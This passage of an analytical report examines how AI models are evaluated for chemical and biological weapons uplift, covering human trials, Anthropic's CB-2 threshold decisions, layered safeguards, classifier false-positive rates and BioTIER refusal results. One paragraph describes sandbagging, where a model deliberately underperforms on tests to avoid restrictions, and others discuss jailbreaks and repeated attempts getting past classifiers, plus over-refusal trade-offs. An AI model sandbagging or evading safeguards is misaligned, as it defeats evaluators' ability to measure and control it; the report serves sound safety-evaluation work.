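For the same reason, the result does not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was 6.6%, that interval runs from about one success to about 13 among the 77 people who had models.

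The researchers had expected far more successes, and planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The individual tasks had more successes, so Hong and colleagues combined all five in one analysis. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and a large benefit. Its upper limit is the same as for the main measure, but the main measure was completion of all three core tasks, not success at one typical task. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

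There were other signs that the models helped. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to choose. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text for showing how to handle cells.

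A developer could reasonably use the trial to argue that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage in the laboratory, but not that they gave none. The distinction matters because experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

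The trial left out several obstacles that an attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to connect the tasks into one continuous project. The trial also involved only novices, so it is relevant to thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 but provides very little evidence about CB-2. METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials with expert teams now, because recruiting experts and defining success for a novel design will be harder.

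The Frontier Model Forum has announced a trial in which novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure with AI or with only the internet. The announcement contains no results and appears to concern the trial by Hong and colleagues, who describe a closely matching design and name the same two funders, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. It therefore probably adds no evidence beyond that trial.

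### Why tests give misleading results

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators may limit how long the model reasons, withhold useful tools or allow only one attempt. In trials with people, participants may not know how to use the model well. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, yet 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. The remedy is to use the strongest settings and suitable tools, train participants properly, and test the model alone as well as with people. If the model does much better alone, the trial probably underestimates what a skilled user could achieve.

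Refusals can hide ability in a similar way. If an evaluator scores a refusal as zero, the model appears unable to do something it declined to do. This error would be dangerous if a user later found a way around the refusal. Evaluators should test a version of the model without safeguards where they can, and report refusals separately from wrong answers. Liu and colleagues corrected their scores for refusals and marked a result as uncertain when a model had refused on at least half of its attempts.

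A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it recognised a test and had learned that a high score would lead to restrictions. Repeating the test would not solve the problem, because the model could underperform every time. Evaluators can train a copy of the model on similar tasks, which may bring out an ability it has been holding back. They can also check whether it fails at a dangerous task while succeeding at a harmless one that requires the same skills. Neither method is certain to expose a model that underperforms consistently.

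Once most models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer distinguish between them. Developers can write harder tests, preferably with unpublished questions so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but METR notes that models tend to overtake experts on new benchmarks within months. Developers will therefore need trials with people to find out what high scores mean in practice.

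Those trials, however, are slow, and models change quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. By June 2026, Liu and colleagues had published results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the best laboratory evidence was still about models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of model refusals, also concludes that trials with people are too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves.

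METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using benchmarks to test each model in between. Alternatively, a trial could recruit participants continuously as models appear. METR acknowledges that this approach depends on being able to strengthen safeguards after release. It would not work for a model that people had already downloaded, because the developer could not withdraw it if a later trial found a problem. METR also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

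### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can judge whether evaluators avoided these errors only if developers publish enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to explain six things:

- which threat the test concerns, and what result would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability;
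- how many questions or tasks the test contains, what an example looks like, and how graders scored the answers;
- which exact version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they brought out its best performance;
- how well the model did, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the result is;
- who the human experts were, how they took the test, and how their conditions differed from the model's;
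- what they concluded about the risk, what evidence would have changed their minds, and whether anyone disagreed.

Developers should state how long they had to interpret the results before release, and what performance they expect from models in the near future. A developer with two days to consider a surprising result may reach a less reliable conclusion than one with a month.

If a developer reported only that its model had beaten expert virologists on the VCT, without mentioning the time limit, the ban on asking colleagues or the strict scoring, readers could easily take the result to mean more than it does.

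Because some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues let developers show sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body instead of the material itself. Outsiders then have to trust the body's judgement, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

The standard covers how well developers report a test, so a company could follow it fully and still run a poor test. Compliance was also low at first. According to Gupta and colleagues, the standard's creators found no model report that met all its criteria.

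NTI runs a working group with Concordia AI to make results from different organisations comparable. The participants work for organisations that evaluate models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan to produce a shared reporting template, a classification of tests and a research agenda.

The group distinguishes between tests of capability, tests of safeguards and studies of uplift. A model that refuses every harmful request may have effective safeguards, but the refusals do not show that it lacks the underlying ability. A report on an uplift study should describe the participants, the tasks, the resources each group had, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. With that last detail, readers of the Hong trial would see at once why its main result was inconclusive.

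Participants will independently decide what safeguards or release decision the same test result supports. If they disagree, the exercise should show whether they interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or had different thresholds. The group will not certify models, and because it will work only from public information, it cannot check a company's claims about unpublished tests.

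### Chemistry has less evidence

Nearly all the studies described so far concern biology. The VCT, ABC-Bench and the Hong trial contain no equivalent tests of chemical weapons work, and the tasks Zhang and colleagues used were chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. The most substantial evidence on chemistry comes from 137 participants in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

Forty-five participants wrote plans with the model from the start, 47 worked without it, and 45 used it to revise plans they had already written. The model did not improve the technical quality of the plans enough to meet the researchers' standard. It improved some operational parts of the revised plans, but not enough to count as material uplift.

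Yet experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological ones. Good instruction may have made little difference because participants could find much of the same information online, or because they did not use the instruction well. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

By the lowest of the study's averages, the experts also gave the chemical plans made with the model about an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, and the biological plans a 2.6% chance. These numbers describe how feasible the plans looked, not uplift. A plan can look feasible because the task is easier or the public information is already good.

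Written plans are a particularly limited test for chemistry, because a grader can only estimate, not observe, whether someone would obtain the ingredients and make enough of the agent. Researchers could learn more by asking novices to make harmless compounds that require similar skills, as Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills its method could cover in future.

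## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each result and what to assume about untested steps. Anthropic's June 2026 decision on Claude Mythos 5 is a useful example because the company published its reasoning and admitted that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

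Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards, including filters on advanced biology. It released Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to a few vetted partners.

Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capability, which concerns known weapons. The company was not fully confident that the model had crossed this threshold, but it had been unable to rule this out for weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to treat a stronger one differently. It was harder to judge whether the model had also crossed CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce specialists on whom novel weapons depend, but Anthropic decided that it had not.

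### The automated tests

The table shows the five automated tests. The first three concern known weapons and the last two novel ones.

| Test | Task | Comparison | Mythos 5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Plan how to acquire a pathogen, from start to finish | 0.80, the score Anthropic considers notable | 0.77 and 0.91 on two tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot experiments, using images | 0.221, the average for expert virologists | 0.56 |
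| DNA screening | Design working DNA that gets past suppliers' checks | Success for all ten pathogens tested | Success for two of ten |
| RNA design | Predict how well RNA sequences perform, then design better ones | 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology | Above the 75th percentile for design and the 90th for prediction |
| Capsid prediction | Predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble | ESM-2, a protein model, used alone | Better than ESM-2, and the highest median of any model tested |

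Mythos 5's virology scores are close to those of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which scored 0.81 on the first long task and 0.57 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic attributes the lower score on the first task to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earned marks. A model's writing style can therefore determine whether its score passes a cut-off.

The RNA test is more relevant to CB-2. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished sequences, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The 57 people who took the test had two to three hours. The model had a similar time limit and eight attempts, one of which produced a better design than any of the people did. Real research also involves learning from earlier attempts. In a separate set of runs, Anthropic gave the model more time and eight scored reports from earlier attempts, and it improved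 on most measures.

The capsid test uses a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. In some runs, Anthropic supplied training data that could easily mislead a model because they came from a different type of the virus. Several earlier models did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about equally well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Mythos 5 also beat ESM-2, but that result means less because every model Anthropic tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward had done so, and there is no human score for comparison.

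Anthropic says the abilities tested in both cases are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences or predicting how they behave, so success on the tests did not settle whether the CB-2 threshold had been crossed.

### The trials with people

In the chemistry trial, ten chemists with doctorates worked independently on plans for a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift from the model but does not give the two groups' scores. Participants generally rated the help as moderate, meaning they thought it had replaced expertise they lacked. Their plans were plausible on paper but had physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result.

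The biological scenario trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the most help in delivery and the least in acquisition and production. All five chose the same class of agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. No team worked without the model for comparison, so the reported uplift is the participants' own estimate. The reported help with delivery still deserves attention because delivery is the least studied stage.

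The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a tabletop exercise, in which people plan a response to a scenario without carrying it out. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours. They had to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical fungus that an attacker had engineered to resist treatment. Three specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

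Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the teams apparently worked 20 to 48 times as fast. That speedup is also an estimate, because nobody produced a plan without the model.

The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the specialists had the model too. If generalists with the model can match specialists with it, they can probably match specialists without it, which is close to the definition of CB-2. But with only six teams, a random ranking would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five. And because no generalist team worked without the model, nobody can tell whether the model made up for missing expertise or the task never required much specialist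 knowledge.

### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic considered two of Mythos 5's weaknesses most important. The model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced an approach that reviewers thought was new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing, gave optimistic timelines, underestimated how errors accumulate, and sometimes went ahead with a plan after finding a flaw in it. Anthropic also said it could not physically test the biological designs, so it did not know whether they would work.

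Two broader considerations also counted against concluding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and people still needed considerable expertise in both science and using language models to get the best from Mythos 5.

A model could cross the CB-2 threshold even if its own ideas are weak. The threshold assumes a well-resourced team, whose members can have ideas of their own, and a novel weapon could come from a new combination of published methods. If a specialist mainly contributes know-how, a model could replace that person without having original ideas.

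The model's poor judgement is a better reason to doubt that it can replace specialists. Someone has to notice the flaws in a plan, and specialists are the most likely to do so. The tabletop exercise provides some evidence that generalists can manage without them, but the graders assessed written plans, so a mistake that would show up only in the laboratory might not have lowered a team's score.

The lack of physical testing leaves the model's ability uncertain, and is not evidence for or against the threshold having been crossed. A developer who treats it as evidence against crossing is assuming that untested designs would fail. The difficulty of using the model well would hold back a lone novice much more than a team with millions of dollars, which could hire an expert user like those in the exercise.

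Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 cannot replace most forms of world-class expertise, but may now be able to do so in a few areas. A weapons team might need only one specialist, and if that person's field were one of those areas, the model could do what CB-2 describes. Anthropic does not name the areas, so outsiders cannot judge how serious this possibility is.

The wording of the threshold also affected the decision. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the model would probably have met the "significantly help" part of the wording that Anthropic replaced in May, though perhaps not the old wording's higher bar for harm. The system card applies only the new wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only whether a model substitutes for scarce experts,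 and not other ways it could help.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "not crossed". Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 can replace a leading specialist throughout a weapons project, but it may be able to do so for part of one. Anthropic judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any of its earlier models. It also acknowledged that a determined, sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

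### The September retest and an outside review

Anthropic repeated much of this work for the model's successor. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes another tabletop exercise on the same problem, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

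Both exercises suggest that generalists and specialists perform similarly when they have the model. A different group came out ahead in each exercise, so the exact ranking isn't very reliable.

Experts also rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4. This supports the verdict, but the three chemists disagreed so widely that a fourth chemist's rating could easily change the overall picture.

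Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Besides the weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5, it reported that the new model sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and made laboratory plans that ignored practical limits. But the experts had mostly tested an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were worse in that version than in the final model. It says this possibility modestly reduces its confidence in the decision.

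Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed the threshold. However, they were concerned that the decision depended so heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They recommended recruiting more experts and developing new automated tests.

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test underestimated the model, which could use only a million tokens, or pieces of text. These cost about $50 at the public price, while two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. Cost is a rough measure of effort, but models often do better on hard tasks when they can use more computing power. Mythos 5.1 did improve when Anthropic doubled the token allowance and extended the time limit to 24 hours. But in those runs it also had reports from earlier attempts, so the effect of the larger budget is unknown. Anthropic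 could measure that effect by running the same test with several budgets and no reports.

Their most serious criticism was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its verdict by anyone with access to the unpublished evidence. Outside experts had helped run and grade some of the tests, but that is different from checking the conclusion Anthropic drew from them. Such a check can reveal weaknesses in a company's argument. METR used unpublished material to review Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

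### The burden of proof

The way CB-2 is written makes "not crossed" the easier verdict to reach. A developer needs evidence about nearly the whole chain from design to use to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody can ethically test that chain from end to end. One missing or doubtful step is enough to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Even a developer acting in good faith will therefore tend towards "not crossed".

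Suppose evaluators divide the work into five steps and think there is an 80% chance that a model can replace the specialist at any given step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can replace the specialist at all five is only about 33%. The evaluators would conclude that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, even though it would probably succeed at any one step.

That conclusion may be correct, since an attacker also has to complete every step. The reasoning becomes biased when a developer treats an untested step as missing, or overlooks that attackers could complete a missing step themselves. Both problems affect the Mythos 5 decision, because nobody tested the designs physically and a capable team could supply some of the ideas the model lacked.

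For CB-1, Anthropic reversed the burden of proof and assumed that the model had crossed the threshold unless strong evidence suggested otherwise. Applying this rule to CB-2 would be more cautious, but a developer might then have no way to show that a capable model is below the threshold.

The verdict affected the safeguards less than one might expect, because Anthropic restricted advanced biology in Fable 5 anyway, which is much of what crossing CB-2 would have required. But Anthropic did this voluntarily. It could reach the same verdict on another model and add no such restrictions without breaking its rule for CB-2.

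### The precaution of May 2025

Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model's *System card* (2025) reported tests ranging from trials of weapons planning to questions about virology. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 provided the kind of uplift its ASL-3 protections were designed to address, so it released the model with those protections.

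Anthropic thus acted before it had proof of danger in both 2025 and June 2026. In 2025, it was unsure whether a threshold that already came with a set of safeguards had been crossed. In 2026, it had placed the model below the threshold, and decided for itself which extra restrictions were appropriate.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic has since said Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user carry out dangerous biological research. The precaution may still have been necessary, because the ASL-3 protections were aimed mainly at people with basic training, who may benefit from help that a skilled user does not need. The 153-person laboratory trial, which included models of that generation, neither demonstrated a large benefit for novices nor ruled one out. A developer who had waited for that trial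 before adding safeguards would have left the model unprotected for months and still not had a clear answer.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

Developers could make such precautions less discretionary by adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. One proposal would keep the existing thresholds as red lines, but developers would also agree in advance to strengthen safeguards when a model made a particular obstacle much easier to overcome. They would measure this with results they can collect, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct the model. Knowledge and practical work could have separate warning levels.

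For example, a developer might promise to restrict advanced biology if generalists with the model matched specialists in two separate exercises. Mythos 5 would have met the condition in the first exercise, and the developer would then have had to run a second or apply the restriction while it waited. Outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise. The developer would also have to act even without evidence about the whole chain.

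Google's alert threshold is already an early warning of this kind, but it does not commit the company to new safeguards. The proposed levels would be stricter if each one required a specific safeguard.

Small trials would make unreliable triggers. The ranking of specialists and generalists reversed between the June and September exercises, so a rule based on which group scored higher would have produced opposite results for two similar models. Larger trials would be more reliable, but they cost more and take longer. A developer could require two results that agree, though the delay might defeat the purpose of an early warning.

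A warning level can also be too easy to reach. For example, most recent models would now reach one set at the virologists' score on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it would not help much to identify which models need stronger protection. A warning level tied to a single stage could also restrict legitimate research while barely reducing the overall risk.

Warning levels would therefore work best for safeguards that a developer can introduce quickly and later relax. They are worth adding even though exact cut-offs are hard to choose, because developers already make these decisions. A published rule would at least show outsiders what evidence the developer had agreed to act on before it knew the results.

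### Later models

Anthropic (2026) reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1, but red teamers found that it still struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. Anthropic kept the broader biology restrictions. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with CB-1 safeguards but without those restrictions, because it judged both much less capable than Opus 5.5 of developing novel weapons.

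Haiku 5.5, released in October, went through only automated tests. Anthropic reasoned that it could not have crossed the CB-2 threshold because more capable models had not. This saves time and is reasonable if the verdicts on the stronger models are right, but any mistake in them would carry over to Haiku 5.5. The models also rank differently on different tasks. Haiku 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, although it struggled to turn its predictions into designs.

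A company's public releases don't necessarily show how capable its most advanced model is. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Verdicts from other companies are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra was for cyber abilities, not biology. A verdict on Google's Gemini 4 would not be equivalent to a CB-2 verdict, because Google's critical level does not cover well-funded teams.

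## Safeguards on a model the developer hosts

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, and users reach them over the internet. The developer can therefore check every request, cut off a user and quickly change the protections. It can do almost none of this for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Six layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists measures against biological misuse and the limits of each. The earliest is filtering the training data. Developers use keyword filters and classifiers to find and remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. A model can't reveal a protocol it never learned, whether to a user or to someone who steals a copy of it. But filtering can also remove knowledge that is useful for vaccine research, and a model may still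 work out a missing method from harmless information, or look it up if it can search the web. Developers can instead try to make a trained model unlearn dangerous knowledge, though the Forum warns that certain prompts or a little further training can sometimes bring it back.

The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, then reward the responses that human or AI raters prefer. This stops people who ask openly. It changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its knowledge, so a jailbreak can still extract the information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refinement that would suit biology. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can be stricter with a few people than with everyone else.

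Classifiers run separately from the model, so a jailbreak has to get past both. They mostly judge one exchange at a time, so they have trouble detecting a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts.

Account monitoring can catch some of these projects because it covers a user's behaviour over days or weeks. The developer can then investigate or suspend the account, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. A suspicious pattern is difficult to define without invading privacy or flagging ordinary researchers. The Forum points out that a refusal may also interfere with monitoring by prompting an attacker to change tactics and become harder to detect. One experimental alternative to refusing is to slow down or degrade the answers without telling the user, but this could badly mislead a scientist flagged by mistake.

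Some attacks will get past these safeguards, so developers also need to fix weaknesses quickly. Anthropic uses bug bounties and threat intelligence to help find them, and OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. A fix doesn't remove knowledge an attacker has already gained. It helps most against long projects, because someone who needs the model's advice for months will probably lose access partway through.

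Weight security protects most of the other layers, including refusal training, which a thief could undo by training the model further. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and isolated its internal systems more strictly. Anthropic warned that a determined state might get hold of the unprotected Mythos 5. It added that it did not think such states were prioritising the attempt, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market, though this comparison is reassuring only if those models are well protected.

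The table gives a rough judgement of whom each layer stops.

| Layer | Mainly stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Novices who depend on the model for the missing knowledge | Experts who have the knowledge already, or anyone who can find it elsewhere |
| Refusal training | People who ask openly | People who disguise their purpose or use a jailbreak |
| Classifiers | People whose jailbreak fools only the main model | Skilled teams who can make each request look like ordinary research |
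| Account monitoring | People who need many sessions and keep using one account | Groups with many accounts or false identities |
| Rapid repair | People who copy a known jailbreak | Whoever found it first, until the developer notices |
| Weight security | Most criminals and outside hackers | The most capable states and sophisticated insiders |

Adding layers of safeguards helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each miss one harmful project in ten. If their failures are independent, only one project in 1,000 will get past all three. But if all three miss the same projects, perhaps because users convincingly present them as vaccine research, one in ten will still get through. Developers therefore need to test the layers together as well as separately.

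### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It kept its usual ASL-3 classifiers against known weapons and added new ones that blocked almost all biology. When a new classifier fired in the Claude apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. Businesses using Fable 5 through the company's API got a refusal and a reason by default, but could choose to send the request to a weaker model, according to Anthropic.

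Rerouting, which Anthropic calls fallback, reduces the harm from a false positive. A student whose question about enzymes is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from the weaker model, and a malicious user gets no more help than that model can give. This works only if the substitute is weaker, so Opus 5.5, which roughly matches Mythos 5.1 in biology, would be a poor substitute without restrictions of its own.

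Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. It wants to block the first two. It also deliberately blocks some very likely harmless requests, because the classifier cannot yet reliably separate them from dual-use ones. At launch, this safety margin included most ordinary biology.

A wide margin makes sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *b* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *h* the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

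$$p\,h > (1-p)\,b, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If answering a harmful request is a million times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block anything with more than about a one in a million chance of being harmful. A new classifier is rarely accurate enough to rule out that small a chance for questions near the boundary between harmful and harmless, so it has to block many of them. The figure of a million is a guess, but the conclusion holds for any large ratio. The developer can safely block fewer harmless requests by training a classifier that better distinguishes them from harmful ones.

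Anthropic could also relax the classifier later, but it could not take back a dangerous answer. It estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Launching early presumably also suited the company commercially, while the drawbacks fell mostly on biologists. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, fears that people could still get round the safeguards led to US government restrictions, since lifted, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 worldwide.

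Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate restricted from allowed content, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the version it announced on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Fable 5 could now help people understand laboratory results and symptoms, learn biology and do more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it would give vetted researchers access. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards in September.

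The 85% figure is the drop in rerouted biology requests, not a false-positive rate. If the old classifier had rerouted 1,000 requests, the new one would reroute about 150, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of those 150 are harmless. Anthropic also gave no detection rate in the announcement, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research. A classifier can reroute fewer requests because it has become more accurate or because it misses more harmful ones. Anthropic could show which happened by publishing both versions' results on the same set of harmful requests.

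### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious users are rare. Suppose people hold 10 million biology sessions in a month, and one in a million is malicious. The classifier flags 99% of the malicious sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results before and after a revision that cuts false flags by 85% without missing any more malicious sessions. All the numbers are invented.

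| | Original classifier | 85% fewer false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | About 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | About 50,000 | About 7,500 |
| Chance that a flagged session is malicious | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 760 |
| Time to review every flag, at ten minutes each | About 8,300 hours | About 1,250 hours |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 52 | 8 |

The revision greatly reduces the work of human review, but reviewers would still read hundreds of harmless conversations for each malicious one, and could easily miss the malicious one. Even a classifier that caught every malicious session would hardly change this, because it would add only one true flag every ten months.

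A single flag is weak evidence, so a developer should respond to it mildly. The developer can reroute after every flag, because an honest user loses little. Suspending accounts after one flag from the original classifier would cut off about 5,000 honest users for each malicious one.

Human reviewers are more useful after a second automatic check, perhaps one that compares a flagged session with the account's history. If this check kept nine in ten of the malicious sessions and one in 100 of the harmless ones, then after the revision reviewers would see about nine malicious sessions and 75 harmless ones. One person could read them all in two days. But this estimate assumes the two checks make different mistakes. A virologist whose vocabulary triggers the first check will often trigger the second too, so the remaining false flags would fall repeatedly on the same scientists.

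The 99% detection rate is also less protective than it looks, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would also trigger about 99 flags, which account monitoring could easily detect as a pattern if they all came from one account, but much less easily if the attempts were spread across 100 accounts.

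### A common standard

Outsiders need comparable information to judge whether one company's safeguards are better than another's. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false positives on harmless requests.
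2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and what the model can do once they have.
3. Assess each major form of deployment separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Explain how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards.
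6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
7. Add other forms of oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's own restrictions.

Fable 5 shows why the third recommendation matters. It has the same weights as Mythos 5 but very different safeguards, so a single verdict on the underlying model would be meaningless. The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness in thresholds. Anthropic treated both Opus 4 and Mythos 5 as CB-1 models, although Mythos 5 was far more capable. A developer following GovAI's advice would have said beforehand what kind of increase in capability called for restrictions as broad as Fable 5's.

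GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a framework in which evaluators would assess every layer of safeguards and combine the results into "safeguard levels", which would help people judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different threat actors.

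If evaluators simply average the results, excellent classifiers could hide poor weight security, even though classifiers do nothing to stop a state that steals the model. It would be safer to find each actor's easiest route around the safeguards and base the level for that actor on it. The same deployment might then rate well against novices and poorly against states.

### BioTIER: refusing the right things

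*BioTIER*, built by SecureBio, is the nearest thing to the shared benchmark that GovAI wants. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. A public model should refuse 398 of them, of which 249 are about the most dangerous topics and 149 are about dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. It should answer the other 144, which are either about harmless biology or general questions close to dangerous subjects.

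SecureBio asked 52 models each question ten times. It counted a blocked request as a refusal, and three smaller models voted on whether the remaining responses contained what the user had asked for. It retested four of the 52 models on 2 July 2026. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Refused what it should, first test | Refused what it should, July | Answered what it should, first test |
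|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | Not retested | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | Not retested | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | Not retested | 98–100% |

The strictest models also refused harmless questions most often, which suggests a trade-off. But most of these mistaken refusals were on questions close to dangerous subjects, so the models were misjudging the boundary rather than avoiding biology altogether. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a developer can raise refusals of dangerous questions with little effect on harmless ones. Between the two tests, Google began blocking requests before they reached the model. The share of dangerous questions refused rose by 28 percentage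 points, while the score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two.

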